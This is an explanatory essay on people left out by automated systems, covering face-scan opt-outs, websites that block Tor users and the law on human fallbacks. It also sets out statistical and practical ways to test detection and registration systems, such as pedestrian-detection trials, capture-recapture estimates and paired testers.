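Travellers can have good reasons to refuse a face scan even if they have nothing to hide. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reports that in 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data. The details are classified, so travellers can't judge how serious the weakness is. TSA is also adding automated gates that use biometric checks, according to *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air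 travel* (Liang, 2026). If airports replace staffed desks with these gates, travellers who don't use them will wait longer, even if they keep the right to refuse.

### Websites that turn away private browsers

People at an airport can at least ask an officer, but people who use privacy-protecting browsers often have no alternative. Tor Browser, for example, passes a user's traffic through several volunteers' computers, so a website receives the address of the last computer instead of the user's. Many people share that address, so if the site blocks it because one of them sent spam, the others lose access too.

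*Do You See What I See*, by Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, found that some sites gave Tor users "second-class treatment" by rejecting them outright, limiting what they could do or setting them extra hurdles. The Benton Institute's *Some web sites turning law-abiding Tor users into second-class citizens* gives their figure as 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular sites. A later study, *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*, found that at least 25.8% of sites treated Tor users worse on the home page, and 31.7% did when three further pages from each site were included. The two studies' figures don't show how much the problem grew, because the later study used more ways of detecting poor treatment, such as checking whether sites sent Tor users an old version of a page.

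Users can easily mistake a block for a fault, and someone who believes a site is broken has no reason to ask for another way in. Lantern summarises a 2026 project called ReporTor, which collected problem reports from Tor Browser users. Broken content accounted for 17% of the reports. When the researchers investigated, several sites returned a "forbidden" error code to Tor Browser but loaded normally in Firefox. In another 8% of reports, the first page loaded but a later login step failed without explanation.

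Systems can also block people by accident. Cloudflare, which screens visitors for many websites, blocked some people who used lesser-known browsers such as Pale Moon and SeaMonkey. TechRadar's *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers* reports that the affected sites included Cloudflare's own community forum, where users might have gone for help. Cloudflare has since announced a programme for browser developers. The company says that some browsers lack features its checks rely on, and that strict privacy settings can stop the checks from running.

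By the criteria above, these sites do worse than TSA because they often offer no alternative. An online shop could accept telephone orders, and a bank could let existing customers prove who they are with a physical security key, whatever browser they use. A site that only publishes information could let anyone read it.

### The law on human and offline service

European law on the digital identity wallet comes closest to requiring an equal fallback. The wallet is a phone app for proving one's identity or age, and each EU country is due to offer one by the end of 2026. Under the 2024 regulation that created it, using the wallet is voluntary. Nobody may restrict non-users' access to services or jobs or put them at a disadvantage, and other existing means of identification must remain available. These rules cover added cost and delay as well as outright refusal. But the other means may also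 be digital, so the regulation doesn't guarantee anyone a counter or a paper form.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on a contract or on agreement, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on it.

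These rights help someone who has received a decision, but they are hard to use for a person who was never on the list, because there may be no decision to contest and no letter explaining how to contest it.

US federal rules on opting out of AI have become weaker. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies use AI, told them to let people choose a human alternative in decisions affecting their rights, where practicable. The White House promised, for example, that travellers could refuse airport face scans without delay or losing their place in line. In April 2025 a new memorandum, M-25-21, replaced this policy and dropped the general requirement to offer an opt-out. For "high-impact" uses it requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but an appeal comes after the harm that an opt-out can prevent.

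A separate Homeland Security directive gave American citizens a right to refuse some face scans, but the department removed it from its website in February 2025, according to Buolamwini and colleagues. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) calls the directive's status unclear. The airport opt-out therefore depends largely on TSA policy, which the agency could change.

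Some local laws in Europe protect offline service directly. In 2024 the Brussels region adopted an ordinance that requires public bodies with online procedures to keep offline ones too, including a counter, a telephone line and post. The ordinance makes an exception where this would be a disproportionate burden, which bodies short of money may be tempted to interpret broadly. In Switzerland, voters in Geneva in 2023 and Neuchâtel in 2024 added a right to digital integrity to their cantons' constitutions, both with more than 90% in favour. This right includes a right to an offline life. It is broader than the Brussels rule but much vaguer, since it doesn't specify which services must have a counter or how long people may have to wait there.

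### Cost, fraud and breakdowns

Offline service is expensive. The British government's *Digital Efficiency Report* of 2012 estimated that, for some services, an online transaction cost about a twentieth as much as one by telephone and a fiftieth as much as one in person. If an online transaction costs £1, a visit to the counter costs £50, and 5% of people use the counter, the average cost is

$$0.95 \times £1 + 0.05 \times £50 = £3.45$$

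Keeping the counter more than triples the average cost compared with putting everyone online, but the service still costs 93% less than it would if everybody came in person. In practice the saving is smaller, because an office's rent doesn't fall when fewer people visit. Agencies can share that cost. France has more than 2,700 "France services" offices, where the same staff help people with paperwork from several public bodies.

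The worry about fraud is also reasonable, because a cheat will choose whichever route has the weaker check. A traveller with a borrowed passport might well prefer an officer to a camera, since people are not very good at matching unfamiliar faces. In a 2014 study, White, Kemp and colleagues found that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else.

Websites face a similar problem on a larger scale. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought half a million requests to a test site from 20 services that sell disguised bots. About 53% of the requests got past one commercial bot detector and 45% got past another. The researchers' own filter, which looks for contradictions in what a browser reveals about itself, reduced the share that got through by nearly half.

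The same filter correctly passed 96.84% of traffic from real users and wrongly flagged the other 3% or so. Those errors may not be spread evenly across users. If 3% of a site's genuine traffic came from people with unusual privacy settings, the filter could flag every one of their requests and still achieve that score. A site that uses such a filter therefore needs another way to let in the people the filter flags, such as a login code or a short delay.

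To guard against fraud, the fallback's check should be as strong as the main one but use different evidence. An officer who is unsure that a face matches an ID can ask for a second document. An agency can also audit the same share of randomly chosen cases from each route to see whether the fallback attracts more fraud, without treating everyone who uses it as a suspect. Andhra Pradesh let officials freely override failed biometric matches, and theft from its payment schemes still fell.

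People who are happy with the main route also benefit from the fallback when the main route fails. In September 2025 a cyberattack disabled check-in software at several European airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin, and staff checked passengers in by hand. Brussels still had to cancel many flights, because manual check-in could not handle a normal day's passengers. A fallback staffed for the few who need it every day won't be large enough for everyone in an emergency, but some staff will already know the procedure and have the equipment.

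## How to test for failures on people missing from the data

A system's log leaves out everyone the system missed, so every test needs ground truth from another source. This could be a tester who knows that a wheelchair user crossed the road at 9:14, or a survey that finds people missing from the register. Each source has its own gaps, so a careful tester uses several.

### How many trials are enough

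The most direct test is to put a person or a dummy in front of the system and watch what it does. Suppose a car detects a wheelchair user in 30 trials out of 30. Its true miss rate could be zero, or it could be several percent and the tester was lucky. If the miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers rule out any $p$ that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest miss rate they can't rule out is

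$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ once there are 30 trials or more.

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty perfect trials are consistent with a car that misses nearly one wheelchair user in ten. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 1% takes about 300 trials with no misses, or about 470 with one miss. A car that misses one person in 1,000 still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 300 trials. Testers should decide in advance what to do about a miss, because they may be tempted to call the first one a fluke and start again.

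Comparing two groups takes even more trials. If a car fails to detect 2% of people on foot and 4% of wheelchair users, a tester needs about 1,100 trials with each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference.

The trials also need to vary in whatever might cause a miss. Three hundred runs with one wheelchair on one night only measure how the car responds to that wheelchair on that night. If a detector fails on some wheelchair designs and not others, the relevant sample size is the number of designs tested. A car that passes with ten designs could still fail on 26% of all designs, however many times the tester repeats each one.

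### Who the test dummies represent

Vehicle tests use dummies on moving platforms because asking volunteers to step in front of a car at 60 km/h would be too dangerous. In 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires new cars and other light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that responds to vehicles and pedestrians. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers in Europe, describes its current tests in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026).

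Both programmes use pedestrian dummies from the same international standard. One dummy represents a man of average build and the other a child of about seven. Both have swinging legs and wear a dark top and blue trousers.

| | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian dummies | One adult, one child | One adult, one child |
| Adult in the dark | Yes | Yes |
| Child in the dark | No | Yes |
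| Cyclists | None | One adult |
| Wheelchairs, walking frames, canes | None | None |
| Rain or fog on the test track | No | No |
| Result needed | No contact in any run | Points, mostly depending on impact speed |

The dummies can cross the road, walk along it or, in the American tests, stand still in it. In both programmes the child dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes tests with a gap like the one in FMVSS 127, because they also use the child dummy only in daylight.

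Neither programme has a dummy for a toddler, someone pushing a pram or someone who has fallen in the road. In Euro NCAP's crossing tests, the adult dummy walks at 5 km/h or runs at 8 km/h. An optional variation slows the dummy by 2 km/h, but many people who use walking frames move more slowly than even 3 km/h.

Adding a wheelchair user to the tests would require a target soft enough for a car to hit at speed without damage, but which reflects radar as a metal wheelchair does. A dummy has to resemble a person to every sensor under test. Thermal cameras, for example, detect body heat, which an ordinary dummy doesn't have, so the tests in Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* used a heated one. All the cars passed by day, but only the car with FLIR's thermal camera passed every night test. FLIR sells thermal cameras, so an independent laboratory should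 repeat the comparison.

Clothing is much easier to change than a dummy's shape. AAA, the American motoring association, compared a dummy in ordinary clothes with one in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes Euro NCAP trials on four cars in which the adult dummy wore a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still, or crossed beside a second pedestrian. The testers also added parked cars and traffic cones to the scene. Some cars that had scored well in the standard test braked far less effectively after small changes like these.

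Euro NCAP left clothing out of its track tests. Instead, it gives points to manufacturers who show from their own data that the car copes with pedestrians of different appearance. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) calls for at least three video clips of three to five seconds in which the system classifies such a pedestrian correctly. The template also has boxes for the detection rate and false alarms, but manufacturers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive.

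Three clips are very weak evidence because the manufacturer chooses them. If a system missed nine out of ten people in long dresses, the manufacturer could still find three successes in a large enough collection of recordings. Euro NCAP aims only to check that manufacturers have made a reasonable effort, and all the variations together make up a tenth of the pedestrian and cyclist score. Palao and colleagues say that a consumer test must be repeatable in different laboratories at a reasonable cost. That justifies not testing fog on a track, but it hardly justifies leaving out a dress that the researchers had already put on a dummy.

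The two programmes also differ in how they handle failed runs. For Euro NCAP, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speed and impact point. The laboratory then checks a few at random, usually three standard combinations and two harder ones per pedestrian scenario. If a run without added variations falls short of the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more, and both must succeed. Random selection discourages false predictions because the manufacturer can't know which combinations the laboratory will check. But three successful runs give very little information about a car's miss rate, as the first row of the earlier table shows.

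FMVSS 127 allows no repeats, so a car must pass every run. VBOX Automotive, which sells test equipment, contrasts this requirement with the unavoidable variation in outdoor testing. A car that failed one run in 100 would have a 39% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs. Manufacturers can fairly call the rule strict, but it pushes them to aim for a failure rate well below 1%.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving major manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in early tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway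 and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it puzzling that the government was also speeding up approval of self-driving cars. The technical difficulty is real, but pedestrians are most likely to die in the dark, so they would suffer much of the harm from a delay.

### Comparing two lists

A trial can show how a system treats a person the tester presents to it, but not how many people a register has missed. To estimate that number, statisticians use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

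A register can serve as the first catch. Suppose a city has a register of 8,000 older and disabled residents who are entitled to free transport. Outreach workers visit clinics, day centres and food banks, where they meet 500 people who qualify, and 400 of those turn out to be on the register. Let $n_1$ be the number on the register, $n_2$ the number the workers met and $m$ the number on both lists. If the register holds the same share of the people they met as of everyone who qualifies, then $m/n_2 = n_1/N$, and the total is

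$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{8{,}000 \times 500}{400} = 10{,}000$$

The register is therefore missing about 2,000 people, although the workers met only 100 of them. Allowing for chance alone, the total could be anywhere from about 9,600 to 10,500.

The larger risk is that the two lists aren't independent. The workers met 5% of the registered people (400 of 8,000), and the formula is accurate only if they also met 5% of the unregistered ones, but people who avoid registers may avoid outreach workers too.

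| Share of unregistered people the workers met | Unregistered people | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 |

All three rows give the same 100 unregistered people and the same estimate of 10,000. If unregistered people are harder to meet, the estimate is too low, and anyone who avoids both lists doesn't affect it. If the workers deliberately look for unregistered people, the estimate is too high.

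Missed matches push the estimate up. If misspelled names caused the workers to miss 20 of the 400 matches, $m$ would fall to 380 and the estimate would rise to 10,526, which is 526 too high. The city should check apparent non-matches by hand, which may also reveal people whose records its software can't find.

With a third list, such as hospital patient records, a statistician can test whether people on one list are more likely to be on another and correct for it. The third list can't reveal people who avoid all three lists.

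The US Census Bureau uses this method to check its own work. After the 2020 census, interviewers separately surveyed a sample of about 160,000 homes, and staff matched the people living there against the census. The Bureau estimated that the census had undercounted Hispanic people by 5.0%, American Indians living on reservations by 5.6% and children under five by 2.8%. It estimated that the census had overcounted Asian people by 2.6% and white people who aren't Hispanic by 1.6%.

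The census omitted an estimated 18.8 million people, but its national total had a net undercount of only 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero. It had also counted 7.2 million people by mistake, mostly duplicates, and added 10.9 million whom the Bureau believed to exist but had too little information to identify. These largely offset the omissions in the total, though some of the 10.9 million were probably among the people omitted. Checking only the total would have suggested that hardly anyone was missing.

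The check has gaps too. It excluded nursing homes, prisons, student halls, shelters and remote parts of Alaska. It also seems to have missed many of the same young children as the census. Using birth records and other official data, the Bureau estimated that the census undercounted children under five by about 5.4%, nearly twice the check's estimate. An adult who leaves a baby off the census form, perhaps because the child splits its time between two homes, may well leave the baby out of the interview too.

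### Removing a field and rerunning the decision

A tester can find out whether a system penalises people for withholding data by removing an optional field from complete records and running the decision again. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the result comes from the missing field.

The tester picks complete records at random and blanks the field exactly as the live form would, since a system may treat an empty cell, a zero and the word "declined" differently. Each record then goes through the whole service, because testing only the model would miss a form that rejects blanks or a rule that sends incomplete records to the back of a queue. Rerunning some records unchanged also helps, because if their results change too, something other than the blank is affecting the results.

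When someone who withholds data gets a worse result, some or all of the difference may be a lost discount rather than a penalty. Suppose an insurer charges a customer $500 with data from a fitness app and $640 without it, while a model trained only on everyone's base features gives a price of $600. Of the $140 difference, $100 is a lost discount and $40 is a penalty for withholding the data. Without the $600 price, a tester would either count the whole $140 as a penalty or accept the insurer's claim that it was all a discount.

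The tester must also check real non-sharers, because records with a field removed still come from people who share. Suppose the system charges sharers $600 on average, or $605 with one field removed, but charges real non-sharers with the same base features $680. The blank field accounts for only $5 of the $80 difference. The other $75 may arise because many non-sharers have also withheld a phone number or blocked the website's tracking, and the model has learned to treat the combination as risky. Removing one field at a time from complete records would not reveal this effect.

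An insurer can make this comparison without collecting anything new, because it already knows what it charged people who withheld data. Checking whether a medical prediction was right for people who withheld data is harder. Outcomes for patients who share their data don't show what happens to those who don't, so the hospital has to follow up some patients who withheld theirs. The ones who agree to this are probably the least reluctant of that group to share data.

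The same approach can test how well a system finds records. A tester searches for people whose records are known to exist, using a misspelled surname, a former address or two surnames in the wrong order. An invented patient whose registration stalled halfway, as it did for the 5,261 NHS patients, could have exposed that fault within one round of screening invitations. But invented patients can test only for faults that somebody thinks of, and nobody suspected this one for sixteen years.

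### Sending test applicants through the fallback

An agency can test its fallback by sending pairs of applicants with the same circumstances to request the same service. One applicant in each pair uses the app, and the other asks for a person or a paper form. The agency then compares whether each applicant got the service, how long it took, what it cost and what extra questions the staff asked.

Housing investigators have used paired testers for decades. In 2013, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development published the results of more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Estate agents mentioned 11.4% fewer homes to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters. A Black tester working alone would rarely have noticed, because an agent who mentions two of three available homes gives no sign of leaving one out.

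An agency testing a fallback should include people who can't use the main route. A confident 30-year-old pretending to have no smartphone will find the right telephone number faster than an 80-year-old who has never owned a smartphone. But even these testers know the fallback exists, because somebody has told them to use it. To find out how many people never learn of it, as happened to many travellers at airport face scans, the agency has to ask people who gave up or never applied.

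The staff who serve the testers shouldn't know which visits are tests, but senior managers must approve the exercise so that nobody reports the testers for fraud. The agency should also reverse any payment the testers receive and keep their visits short, because real applicants are waiting behind them.

### Breaking sensors on purpose

Systems often have a default response for when a sensor fails, but it may go untested for years if the sensor keeps working. Testers can check the response sooner by covering a camera lens with mud, unplugging the radar or feeding the software the same picture repeatedly, each time with a dummy in the vehicle's path. They should record whether the system protected the dummy and whether it alerted the operator. The worst result is that the system does neither and keeps driving.

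Euro NCAP already runs a similar test with the camera that watches the driver. Its protocol lets cars brake less readily for an attentive driver than for a distracted one. The laboratory may cover the camera so that the car can't detect whether the driver is attentive, and the car must then perform better than the minimum allowed with an attentive driver. The American proposal of November 2026 would add a procedure for checking that automatic brakes can detect a malfunction and warn the driver.

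Fault tests can't find people whom a working sensor misses.

### Checking one sensor with another

Testers can find people a working sensor has missed by comparing its results with those of a second sensor at the same place and time, which should fail for different reasons. For example, a thermal camera can check a street camera that works poorly in the dark. A person counting with a clicker is better than either camera at recognising someone in a wheelchair who is covered by a blanket.

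The comparison uses the same formula as the two lists. Suppose 1,000 people pass a camera and a second sensor, 800 in good light and 200 in the dark. Each sensor detects 95% of people in the light and 50% in the dark, and the two sensors' misses are independent within each condition.

| | Camera | Second sensor | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 760 | 760 | 722 | 800 |
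| Dark | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Everyone together | 860 | 860 | 772 | 958 |

A tester who pools all the data estimates that there were 958 people when there were actually 1,000. Pooling also makes the camera look more reliable than it is, because it missed 10% of the people the second sensor found but 14% of everyone there. Both errors arise because the two sensors work badly in the dark and so tend to miss the same people. Estimating the totals for light and dark separately removes the error here, but only because the tester knows that lighting matters and recorded it. If both sensors also missed people behind a parked van, splitting the data by light wouldn't correct for that.

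People can act as the second sensor for recordings a company already has. Reviewers should watch randomly chosen clips in which the software logged nobody. The usual mistake is to review only the clips it flagged, where it had already registered somebody. If one in 1,000 of the unflagged clips contains a missed person, reviewers need to watch about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Choosing more clips from places like school gates at night improves their chances, but they must then correct for that choice when they calculate an overall rate.

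### Reports from bystanders

People outside a system often know about its failures before the operator does. Yet in 2023 they had no easy way to report a dangerous self-driving car to US regulators, which is partly why NHTSA didn't know how many pedestrian incidents involved Cruise cars. Two of the four incidents the agency was investigating appeared in videos posted on Reddit, according to 404 Media.

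NHTSA's online complaint form required the vehicle identification number, which manufacturers generally print inside the door frame. Owners can find the number on their own cars, but a pedestrian can't read it on a robotaxi that has just driven past. A San Francisco transport official noted that the obvious alternative was a telephone hotline, which few people would call. NHTSA told the city it was working on removing the requirement and, in the meantime, suggested a form meant for products such as bike racks and floor mats.

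Since then, the clearest new reporting channel has been for the police. A California law that took effect in July 2026 allows officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule to send a notice to its manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department. If a pedestrian has to jump out of a robotaxi's way, an officer must have seen it to send a notice, and federal crash reports don't cover near misses. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that NHTSA has also withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme under which companies would have given the agency more information about their self-driving cars.

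A better channel would ask a bystander only for the time, the place and what happened. The company records where each car goes, so it can work out which one was involved. A large number painted on every vehicle would help, and so would a telephone line for people who don't want to fill in a form. Reports should go to the regulator as well as the company, because if only the company receives them, it can decide that none of them matters.

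Bystander reports, like residents' pothole reports in Boston, come only from people willing to send them, so they can't measure a miss rate. But one confirmed report can prove that a failure exists. The investigator can then check the car's log for the same moment. If the log has no entry for the person, the failure was silent, and engineers can use the recording to choose what kind of person or scene to test next.

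### A test plan for a driverless minibus

Suppose the city with the 8,000-person register plans to carry those residents in driverless minibuses. People book by app or telephone. The bus picks them up where they are if they share their phone's location, and otherwise at a stop. Cameras and lidar detect people at the stops and on the road.

The city should begin with the outreach survey, because its findings help decide whom to include in the other tests. The workers ask each of the 100 unregistered people they met why they weren't on the list. Suppose 45 had applied but their applications were lost, 35 had never heard of the service and 20 didn't want to register. Scaled up to 2,000 people, that is about 900 lost applications, 700 people to inform and 400 to leave alone. More advertising wouldn't help the first group, who need better record matching.

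The remaining tests might look like this:

| Test | Size | When the city should act |
|---|---|---|
| Track runs in the dark | 300 each with dummies representing wheelchair users, people with canes or frames, and children | Any miss |
| Location removed from past bookings | 1,000 bookings | Average wait at the same stop rises by over two minutes |
| Paired test riders, app and telephone | 100 pairs | More telephone bookings fail, or they take over ten minutes longer |
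| Camera covered, lidar unplugged, data link cut | 30 runs for each fault | The bus drives on, or nobody gets an alert |
| Observers at stops | 200 randomly chosen hours, by day and night | The bus passes anyone who is waiting |
| Number to call or text on every bus and stop | Permanent | A confirmed report has no matching log entry |

At ten minutes a run, the 900 track runs would take 150 hours, or about 19 eight-hour nights. Each set of 300 should use many different wheelchairs, canes, coats and walking speeds. The city will need custom dummies for the first two groups, since neither FMVSS 127 nor Euro NCAP supplies them.

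The booking test is meant to detect an unintended penalty. If riders who don't share their location have missed more buses, the scheduling software may have learned to serve them last. The city should therefore also compare these riders' waits with those of riders who shared their location but had it removed by the testers.

The limits in the last column are choices, and the city should publish them before testing starts so that nobody can relax them after a bad result. Someone other than the minibus company should run the tests. The 30 runs per fault are too few to show that a failure is rare, but they will probably expose a default that doesn't work at all.

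A city can restrict a service that fails a test instead of ending it. If the buses fail to detect people with walking frames in the dark, the city can run the buses only by day and send staffed vehicles at night until the company fixes the detector. The company should then repeat all 300 runs for that group, and a smaller number for the others, because new software that detects walking frames better may be worse at detecting children.
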